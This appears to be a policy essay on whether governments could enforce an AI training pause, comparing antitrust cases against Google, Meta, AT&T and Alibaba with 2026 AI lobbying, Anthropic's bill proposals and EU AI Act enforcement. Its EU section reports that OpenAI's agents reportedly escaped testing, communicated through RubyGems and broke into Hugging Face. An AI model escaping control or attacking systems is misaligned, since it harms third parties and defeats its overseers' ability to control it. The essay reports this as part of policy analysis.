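The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had kept an illegal monopoly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default on their devices, as Fortune (2025) reported. The government wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 he refused, but ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors and to supply them with search results. He also declined to ban payments for default placement but left room to reconsider, though the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that nobody knows when he might do so.

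Mehta's order lasts six years and gave Google until mid-2026 to carry out most of it, according to PPC Land. In May 2026 he rejected Google's request to suspend the order during the appeal because the required data sharing was "still months away" and so could not yet harm the company, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The data sharing was still not ready by 30 October, and *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) describes a judge losing patience. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the ruling, and the government wants harsher remedies. The court will hear them in January 2027, more than six years after the suit began.

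Google's advantage has meanwhile moved into AI. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, argues that Google built its AI business partly on data it collected through its illegal contracts. Google warned in its appeal that sharing the data would badly damage its ability to compete in AI. In November the technical committee overseeing the remedy told Mehta that AI companies could receive Google's search results too, but not use them for "grounding", which means giving a model search results to base its answers on. If the judge agrees, the case about phone contracts may help Google's AI rivals a little, which the government is unlikely to have planned in 2020.

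A second judge, Leonie Brinkema, has since made a similar choice. She found in April 2025 that Google also held illegal monopolies in advertising technology, but on 2 September 2026 she refused to make it sell its ad exchange. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that she instead ordered changes to how Google runs its auctions, with a monitor, for six years rather than the fifteen the government wanted. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that she expected private lawsuits to give Google a further reason to comply.

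In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges found that Google broke the law and then let it keep the means it had used to do so. He works for an institute that filed briefs supporting the government, and it is too soon to know whether the rules will work. But his complaint fairly describes what the government asked for and what it got. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth over $4.1 trillion when the advertising ruling became public.

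The Federal Trade Commission did worse against Meta. In December 2020 it sued to break up the company over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not proved that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking" (Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025)). By the trial, people were spending much of their time on TikTok and YouTube.

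The agency has appealed, arguing that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig (2026), in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). The court will also hear arguments in that appeal in January 2027 (Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Observers expect the agency to have a hard time, and even a victory might only lead to more hearings.

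The Federal Trade Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and allowed it. Blocking a merger is far easier than undoing it a decade later, and this is probably the most useful lesson from the Meta case for a government during a pause. If the owner of the best legal model tries to buy a struggling competitor, officials should object before the sale.

### China's campaign

China moved much faster. In late October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly attacked Chinese regulation. Ten days later the Shanghai and Hong Kong stock exchanges suspended the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. The sale would have raised a record $34.5 billion, according to Verfassungsblog (2021).

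Chinese officials raided Alibaba on 24 December 2020 and fined it 18.228 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, on 10 April 2021. Alibaba had forced merchants to choose between its services and those of its rivals, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Fined $2.8 Billion in Landmark China Antitrust Ruling* (2021). It had done so since 2015, and the fine equalled 4% of its 2019 domestic revenue (China Justice Observer). Alibaba accepted the penalty the same day, did not go to court, and had to report on its compliance for three years. Three days after the fine, officials summoned 34 other internet companies, including Tencent and Baidu, and gave them a month to correct their practices (Slaughter and May).

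Changing who controlled these companies took longer, even in China. Regulators told Ant to reorganise its business in April 2021. But Ma kept control of Ant until January 2023, 26 months after its share sale was suspended, and Alibaba remained a single company.

The fines were a small part of the companies' losses. The Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Suffers $850 Billion Valuation Loss Amid China's Crackdown on Big Tech* uses Bloomberg figures from July 2023 to put the fall in Alibaba's market value at $620 billion. Ant's valuation fell from the $315 billion or so that investors had expected after its share sale to $78 billion by 2023, according to Ant itself. Together, the two losses come to roughly $857 billion, about 300 times Alibaba's fine.

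Regulators caused only part of the loss. Nobody ever paid the $315 billion at which Ant was valued, and Alibaba was also losing shoppers to a younger rival, Pinduoduo, in a weak economy. Still, investors had seen officials cancel what would have been the largest share sale in history with two days' notice, and could not know which company would be next. Part of the loss came from that uncertainty, which a published law with clear limits could have reduced.

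Competition increased after the exclusivity ban, which let merchants sell on several platforms at once. In late 2023, Pinduoduo's owner briefly overtook Alibaba in market value. The ban probably helped, though Pinduoduo's cheap goods may have helped more.

The government then changed course. It fined Ant about $1 billion in July 2023, and investors took this as the end of the campaign. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ma and other founders to a meeting and urged private companies to expand, and a law to protect private business took effect that May. But officials kept their powers, and in January 2026 the market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Trip.com, the country's largest online travel agency. In an AI pause, companies that expected a similar reversal within two or three years would have good reason to keep their training teams together and wait.

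### What would fit inside a pause

If a government started a case on the day a pause began, then within six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay, it could do what China did to Ant or what the US Commerce Department did to Fable and Mythos in June 2026. No American antitrust case would reach trial in that time.

A two-year pause would be long enough for an action like the one against Alibaba. The order to break up Microsoft would have come 20 days too late, even though the judge skipped the hearing on remedies to save time. In the other American cases, no court would yet have ruled on whether the company had broken the law.

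A ten-year pause could end before an antitrust case had produced a competitive market. If the government sued at the start of the pause and the case moved at the pace of AT&T's, the break-up would take effect with less than eleven months left. AT&T's rivals then needed time to grow, and regulators did not declare the long-distance market competitive until almost 21 years after the suit. A case as slow as the one over Google search would leave the company under no new restriction until a remedies ruling near the middle of the pause. Some cases end without a remedy. The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 and dropped the case 13 years later, in January 1982.

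A long pause would reduce one cause of failure in these cases, which is that products and companies change so much before a court can act. In its Microsoft ruling, the D.C. Circuit remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry", and Meta won partly because its market had changed. If no one could train a more capable model for ten years, the market in year five would look more like the market in year one, and a remedy would be more likely to arrive while it still mattered. Companies would still find new uses for old models and new ways to sell them, so the market would keep changing to some extent.

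Governments can also save time by settling, but a company needs a reason to agree. AT&T gave up its local companies partly because it feared losing at trial and partly because it wanted to escape the 1956 ban on selling computers, which had lasted about 26 years. An AI company under a halt would want permission to train again even more than AT&T wanted to sell computers. Officials who can grant exceptions or decide when the halt ends could therefore offer that permission in return for structural changes that a court might take nine years to order. The danger is that they would weaken or end the halt in return for too little.

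### Quick bans and slow break-ups

Governments may be able to forbid an act quickly but need years to change a company's structure. In China's campaign, for example, officials stopped a share sale in days and a sales practice in months, but needed more than two years to end Ma's control of Ant.

Breaking up AT&T was slow, but American cases that led to rules of conduct also took years. Microsoft and Google escaped a break-up, yet it took 4.5 years to impose rules on Microsoft and 4.9 years to decide on them for Google search. The 1956 AT&T settlement, which was also mainly a ban, took seven years. If the government must prove in court that a company has broken the law, forbidding an act can take almost as long as splitting the company.

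The Chinese orders were fast because officials could act first and leave the company to decide whether to complain. American officials have similar powers in a few areas. The export order against Anthropic that June took effect within hours, and the company obeyed it. So the difference in speed has less to do with democracy than with which law officials use. A statute that set a limit on training and let a regulator enforce it at once would put AI companies in the same position as Anthropic. They could still sue, but they would have to stop training first unless a judge suspended the order.

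When an order is issued quickly, nobody checks it before it takes effect. When a judge moved quickly against Microsoft in 1997, an appeals court found that he had misread the settlement. Alibaba had no realistic way to find out whether its regulator had made a similar mistake. A fast order followed by a quick appeal would be a reasonable compromise for halting AI training, because a wrongly delayed training run can start again later.

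Orders to stop doing something are also easier to enforce than orders to cooperate. Officials could see at once that Ant had not sold its shares, and a judge can tell whether Google has signed a contract he forbade. Orders to share data are harder because someone has to decide which data to share, in what form, with which competitors and with what protection for users' privacy, and the company can dispute each decision.

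In 1968 the telephone regulator ruled that customers could connect other companies' phones to AT&T's network. AT&T then insisted that they use a protective device, which it supplied, and competitors complained that it was slow to deliver them. The problem lasted until the regulator set up its own registration scheme for phones, and by 1979 the devices had become unnecessary. An AI company ordered to give rivals access to its best model could find many similar reasons to delay or restrict access, including some sound safety arguments.

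A halt on training is the simpler kind of order, at least in principle, but checking that a company has stopped training is much harder than checking whether it has listed its shares.

### Where AI differs

AI has more military value than online shopping, so officials may hesitate to weaken the companies that make it. The Defense Department raised a similar objection in 1981, when it argued in a paper that breaking up AT&T would threaten the country's defence communications. AT&T's lawyers put the paper into evidence, and a group of cabinet departments then advised President Reagan to order the case dropped. The case survived because the head of the antitrust division believed in it and the attorney general resented other departments' interference.

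An antitrust chief would have less freedom to act against technology giants today. The last head of the Justice Department's antitrust division stepped down in February 2026, and Trump did not nominate a successor until July. The American Bazaar reports that the Pentagon made a deal in May with eight AI companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, so each can now argue to a court or a president that soldiers rely on its products.

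But a company's military value also makes officials want to control it. The Pentagon came into dispute with Anthropic because it wanted fewer limits on Claude. A defence ministry might therefore support a strict halt on private training as long as its own projects were exempt, a situation with no parallel in the AT&T case.

Foreign competition was also a concern in 1981, when the Commerce Department thought the United States needed an intact AT&T to compete with Japan's telecommunications companies. The argument is much stronger for AI, because a foreign rival could overtake a halted American company in months. China had little reason to worry about foreign rivals when it cracked down on Alibaba. The government decided which foreign retailers could reach Chinese shoppers, and no other country became more powerful because Alibaba sold less. The campaign is therefore weaker evidence than it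 seems that China would be willing to halt AI. The Chinese government's friendlier tone since 2025 also suggests that it now values its technology companies partly for the advantage they give it against the United States.

The largest difference may be how much of the economy depends on AI. Ant ended up worth three quarters less than investors had expected. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so the same fall would cost its shareholders almost $1 trillion, more than Alibaba and Ant lost together. Cloud firms and chipmakers would worry about the hundreds of billions that Anthropic has promised them. Millions of American voters also own shares in the leading AI companies through index funds and pensions. Many of Alibaba's shareholders were foreigners who could not vote in China, and its Chinese shareholders had no meaningful vote either.

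Governments sometimes accept a cost to voters, as the Reagan administration did when it went through with the AT&T break-up, which raised local phone bills. However, AT&T's shareholders received shares in all seven regional companies, so they still owned everything they had owned before. A halt on training would take away growth that investors have already paid for and give them nothing in its place. A government that could easily write such an order and enforce it within days might still back down when share prices fell.

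## How AI companies shape the rules that bind them

Companies can influence a halt long before officials have to enforce it. They pay for election campaigns, send draft bills to lawmakers, sue over rules they dislike and hold most of the technical information a regulator needs. Regulatory capture occurs when this influence leads a law or a regulator to serve the companies it should constrain. AI companies used all these channels in 2026, with mixed success.

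### Money in the 2026 elections

American law lets groups called super PACs spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, funded in part by Anthropic, wants stricter rules.

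According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future's win rate was higher mainly because it gave to many candidates in safe seats.

Crypto and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races with a known result on the morning after the vote, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Across the twelve races, they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Much of the money came from crypto companies, so these results are weaker evidence about AI companies.

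The clearest AI case is South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points. But Democrats did well almost everywhere on election night, so it is hard to know whether the money helped her, hurt her or made no difference.

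Primaries may matter more, because fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, puts Leading the Future's spending on primaries at $27.38 million, about half its total. Leading the Future spent $8 million of this to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who was running for the House. Bores lost, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much, $15 million, to help him.

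Bores's defeat may still have discouraged other lawmakers from pursuing AI safety. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who believes the network wanted to scare lawmakers away from the issue altogether. Election results can't show whether it succeeded, because there is no record of the bills that lawmakers decided not to write.

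Some donors became more cautious in the autumn. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics, and Brockman dropped a planned gift of another $25 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links the industry's change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

The companies could easily afford to try again. The two networks together spent about $117 million, less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. A company that expected to lose years of growth in a halt would have reason to spend many times as much.

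### The fight over state laws

The two networks disagree most about pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill stricter than SB 53, which came up the next year. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned lawmakers SB 53 could do to AI what a 1970 environmental law had done to construction in the state. Anthropic supported the bill because it would formalise what the leading companies already did. A company gives up little by supporting such a law and gains some assurance that its rivals will keep doing the same things.

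Washington has tried several times to stop the states:

- In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a tax bill. Amodei publicly called it "far too blunt an instrument", as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.
- In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts.
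- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws and also to create no new federal body to write AI rules (Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026)).
- In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a trade. States would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI for three years. In return, licensed auditors would inspect the largest developers every six months.

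The fines in that last draft are small for such large companies. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day, about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue. The auditing rules and the freeze would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so companies would know in advance when to lobby.

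There is a reasonable case for pre-empting state AI laws. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, argues that under a patchwork of state laws, no company, large or small, could build products that comply with all of them. He also points out that the White House would let states keep their general laws and decide where data centres go. His argument is stronger for ordinary AI products than for frontier safety, where a few very rich companies could follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

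The main problem with letting federal rules override state AI laws is that states might get little in exchange. OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules shortly before Anthropic did in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out this pre-emption in far more detail than the tests, the danger thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Under such a plan, states would lose their powers at once, and the federal system would come later, if at all.

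A state might even try to impose a partial halt. The eight states suing OpenAI want a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. They also want to stop it from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, until it can ensure they share human values. The states may well lose, and a broad federal law could end such cases before a judge decides them.

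### Anthropic's three proposals

Anthropic has proposed more detailed rules than most of its rivals, so its case best shows how a company's public position can differ from what it asks lawmakers to pass. It published a framework in June, and in October Politico revealed that the company had been circulating a draft bill in Congress. On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments before training, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to block models to control the pace of frontier development.

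| | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| When government can block a model | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | Unacceptable risk, or capability above a threshold without the required safeguards |
| What it can block | Deployment | Development, release and internal use | Training, release and internal use |
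| Who decides | The government, with limits to prevent abuse | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A qualified agency, through a defined process |
| Outside evaluators | Independent, under standards still to come | Registered with Commerce, without a licence | Government staff or licensed private organisations |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | None | None | 60 to 90 days at first |
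| State laws | Congress may override them only with a law at least as strong as the framework | Some overridden | Free to go further in most areas |

The first column comes from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In an essay with the same title, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground if they fail a safety test. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release in the same way.

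The October draft was much weaker than the June framework. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, and that the bill barred every other agency from ordering one. The department could ask only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The June framework had also listed automated AI research as a risk.

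thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, who found further obstacles in the bill. In his reading, the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would then have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin also thought one provision would stop states from enforcing their own laws or court orders against a dangerous model. He concluded that the bill would leave people less protected than they already were.

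Thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a public reply in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill. He said that the thresholds came from California law, that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and that the company would rewrite the section on pre-emption. He also noted that a court could halt a model's internal use. This improves on rules that cover only public releases, because under those rules a company could keep using a dangerous model to build the next one.

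The thresholds are higher than those in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow an order after ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. The bill might still have been useful after the Hugging Face attack, since a judge would consider the risk of future harm rather than the harm already done. But the government would have had to persuade the judge that a catastrophe was about to happen, with evidence that came mostly from the company.

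The November principles would give the government far more power. An agency could block a model that lacked the safeguards required for its capabilities, even if no disaster was imminent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers this to a fixed cap on compute. He still rejects an AI pause, but the principles would have the same effect as one if no company could meet the agency's safety requirements.

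### What the waiting period would do

An agency could extend the waiting period, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The period would be at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait.

The wait limits how many times a year a new model can help build its successor. Even if training took no time, a company could complete at most 26 cycles a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. As long as training a frontier model takes months, a 14-day wait adds little to the total time. If AI shortened the whole process to a few weeks, a 90-day wait would be the main delay.

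In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI argues that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from today's rate. He objects that four cycles a year could still bring very fast progress if each model were much better than the last. The company could also keep using its older models during the wait.

Much would depend on definitions. The wait applies only to a "significantly more capable" model, so a company might release several small improvements that each fall just below that threshold. Safety research would probably be exempt, though it often resembles capabilities research. Tech Trenches points out that under Anthropic's voluntary rule, the company itself decides which research counts as safety. To make that decision instead, an agency would need people inside the company.

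### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics on the right believe Anthropic wants rules that hold back its competitors. Sacks had already accused the leading companies of wanting an exemption from antitrust law. Hot Air adds that Amodei's rules would shut foreign models out of the American market. It also quotes a critic who objects to Anthropic's proposal to apply the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The critic estimates that today's frontier models use about a hundred times as many, and the California and New York laws start at 10²⁶.

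The critics' objection about compute covers only half of the definition. In the June framework, a developer also had to earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, which would exempt nearly all start-ups, whatever the size of their models. But a well-funded challenger could spend that much trying to catch up with Anthropic, so the critics may be right about the few companies most likely to threaten the leaders.

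On the left, the political scientist Dave Karpf and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, also accuse the industry of regulatory capture. Others worry more that the rules will be too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, argue that no one can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They say that if regulators approve models one at a time anyway, companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

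In October, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Trahan and Obernolte that would give regulators broad power to write rules. By 30 November he was much more critical. He liked Amodei's essay, but said that Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill, and that the bill did none of what the essay recommended. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws, and suggested that someone write the bill Amodei described and see whether the company supported it.

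Bullock also gave the best excuse for the weak October draft, which is that a president who disliked a company could abuse a broad power to shut down models. Anthropic has reason to fear this after the export order in June and its dispute with the Department of War. A company would ask for a judge and a high threshold whether it wanted to escape regulation or feared political revenge, so the text alone cannot show which motive mattered more.

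The two accusations can both be true. A law could impose costs on every company while giving the government almost no chance to use its power to block models. Such a law would suit a trillion-dollar company. The blocking power in the October draft fits this description well, but the draft would impose costs on only a few large challengers. The November principles are less convincing as an attempt at capture, because an agency could use them to stop Anthropic's own next model. So far, though, they appear only in an essay, and Anthropic has not lobbied for them.

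### Who examines the models

A regulator that judges models one by one depends on whoever tests them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic in November and found its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR reportedly estimated that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. The article says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the published version. Freedom Bunker is a repost site and a weak source, but if its account is right, lawmakers could not check the estimate that matters most for setting a sensible waiting period.

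Under the October draft, companies could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock warned that without government licences, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Cimino acknowledged the danger of "evaluator shopping" and said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent it. The November principles would partly address this by requiring evaluators to work for the government or hold a government licence.

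Hot Air argues that even licensed evaluators would not be independent of Anthropic. Few people outside the frontier companies understand these models, and many who do belong to the same AI safety movement as Anthropic's founders and have received money from the same donors. These ties are a good reason for conflict-of-interest rules, but they do not prove that anyone has softened a finding. The government could also train its own evaluators, as Britain has done.

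Companies can also satisfy a disclosure law without revealing much. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy that it actually follows. He suspects an uncooperative company could easily game any required risk report.

A fixed limit on compute would be harder to manipulate, because inspectors would count chips and operations instead of judging whether a model was dangerous. Companies would still lobby over the number and the exceptions, but they would have fewer chances to influence decisions about individual models.

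### Promises and lawsuits

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments from AI companies to new laws. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

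The accord may still be useful. Amodei cites it as support for embedded evaluators across the industry, and a company that publicly broke its promise would have to explain why. But the accord also gives lawmakers who dislike regulation an easy reason to do nothing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has similarly told the companies to police themselves without waiting for permission.

The companies that want legislation argue that a voluntary promise can't stop rivals from breaking it. In an earlier essay, quoted by the blogger Lockwood, Amodei wrote that competition would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of AI acting on its own, and that "the only solution is legislation". Recent events support him. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its training run. Amodei has also claimed that Anthropic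 gave up much of its several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models.

This is a good argument for having a law, but it does not show how strict the law should be. A company can sincerely want to bind its competitors and still ask for loose terms for itself.

If Congress passes a strict law, companies can try to narrow it in court. In its dispute with the Department of War, Anthropic won under one statute but lost under the other. The win may also protect other AI companies if the ruling stands. For a halt to survive such challenges, lawmakers would have to define forbidden training precisely and say whether that training must stop during an appeal.

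### How long the rules take

A model on LessWrong estimates how far policy lags behind AI. It allows 1.5 years for the public to become aware of a danger and 2.5 years for governments to adopt a policy, which lobbying then weakens. If the second stage begins when the first ends, the total delay is four years.

The model can be checked against the dates of polls, bills and laws, but it fits them only loosely. California passed SB 53 about two and a half years after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, while Congress had passed no law on frontier safety after more than three and a half years. Public concern can also grow faster than the model assumes. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and by the November election two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. But that concern had been growing all year, partly because of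 data centres, so it is hard to say when the 1.5-year period should begin.

The model assumes the size of lobbying's effect. SB 53 is more modest than the bill Newsom vetoed, but nobody has measured how much of the difference came from lobbying and how much from honest doubts about the first bill. The model also assumes the next law will take as long as earlier ones, which may be wrong in an emergency. Lieu and Moran introduced their shutdown bill two days after the July disclosure, and the Commerce Department acted against Fable without waiting for a new law.

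Even so, a four-year delay would be serious. Training methods could improve so much in that time that a compute limit that seemed right at first would be far too loose when it took effect. Lawmakers would need to let a regulator lower the limit without a new law. That would save time, but it would give companies a permanent reason to lobby the regulator.

### What limits the companies' influence

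Public opinion is currently the strongest check on AI companies' influence. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on unease about data centres and won. These results don't mean that most voters want to halt AI training, because someone worried about electricity bills would give the same answer as someone worried about superintelligence, and cheaper electricity might satisfy the first voter.

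Still, the election brought people into Congress who know AI policy. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, both won seats with help from Public First. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar already have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, though Trump could veto it.

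Employees have some influence because the companies compete for them. Many have signed the open letter on pacing. According to Amodei, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then become more interested in that practice. The claim makes Anthropic look good, but it is plausible while engineers have several job offers. During a halt, engineers might have less bargaining power because companies would need fewer people to train new models. Employees who own shares would also lose money if a halt lasted.

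Federal pre-emption of state laws matters so much because state legislatures can act when Congress does not. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia have opposed federal attempts to override their laws. After the October draft leaked, thezvi warned that supporters of pre-emption might try to pass it before the new Democratic majorities arrive in January. Amodei now wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, which is quite different from what Anthropic's lobbyists had asked for six weeks earlier.

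## Countries without leading AI companies and agreements between states

Most governments have no leading AI company based in their country to constrain. Anthropic, for example, sells to their citizens, banks and ministries, but its headquarters and most of its engineers are in the United States, its home state. Officials in a host state, where a company only sells its services, cannot search its data centres or question the people who train its models.

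A host state controls a company's access to customers in its territory. It can block a service, fine the company, tax its local sales or refuse to buy from it. It can also seize whatever the company keeps in the country, which may be little more than a sales office and a bank account. These powers do not extend to a model that the company trains abroad and uses only internally, because there is no product to block.

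A host state could still threaten to ban all of a company's products if the company broke a halt anywhere in the world. The strength of the threat would depend on the size of the state's market. If a country provided 5% of Anthropic's revenue, a ban would cost the company about $3.4 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. A company that expected to win a decisive lead might accept that loss.

A ban would also hurt the country that imposed it. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the EU's deep reliance on Amazon, Google and Microsoft as a weakness that European officials now recognise. A government whose hospitals run on a company's cloud cannot easily ban that company. The company's home state, however, can cut off the same services without that government's consent. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to switch off its two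 best models, and customers around the world lost access.

### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The EU probably has the strongest legal powers of any host state. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In extreme cases it can have a model withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, covers how companies must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

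So far the Commission has only requested information from companies. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set of requests, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

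The Commission has had trouble finding out what the companies' models did over the summer. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay but does not make clear how serious an incident must be. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no official report on an incident involving RubyGems, a software platform that OpenAI's agents had reportedly used to communicate before they broke into Hugging Face.

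On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

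KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the European Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission now plans formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December but perhaps not until January. The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the replies.

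Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all, because they happened during testing, which the Act partly exempts. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at an Irish law firm, who thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official answered that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in Europe, so the attack on it would meet that condition.

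The Commission has a reasonable case, since the Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from development. But the same official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase. A company could therefore train a model far above the limit set by a halt, and the EU would probably have no legal grounds to act while the model stayed inside the company's systems.

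The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher, which favours fast-growing companies. Anthropic's turnover in 2025 was less than $5.8 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $174 million, less than one day's revenue at its third-quarter pace. If the Commission waited until 2027 and Anthropic's fourth quarter matched its third, the limit would be about $1.5 billion, or eight days' revenue. Neither sum would stop a company from training a model it badly wanted. Losing the European market would be a much stronger penalty, but the Commission has not yet threatened either company with that.

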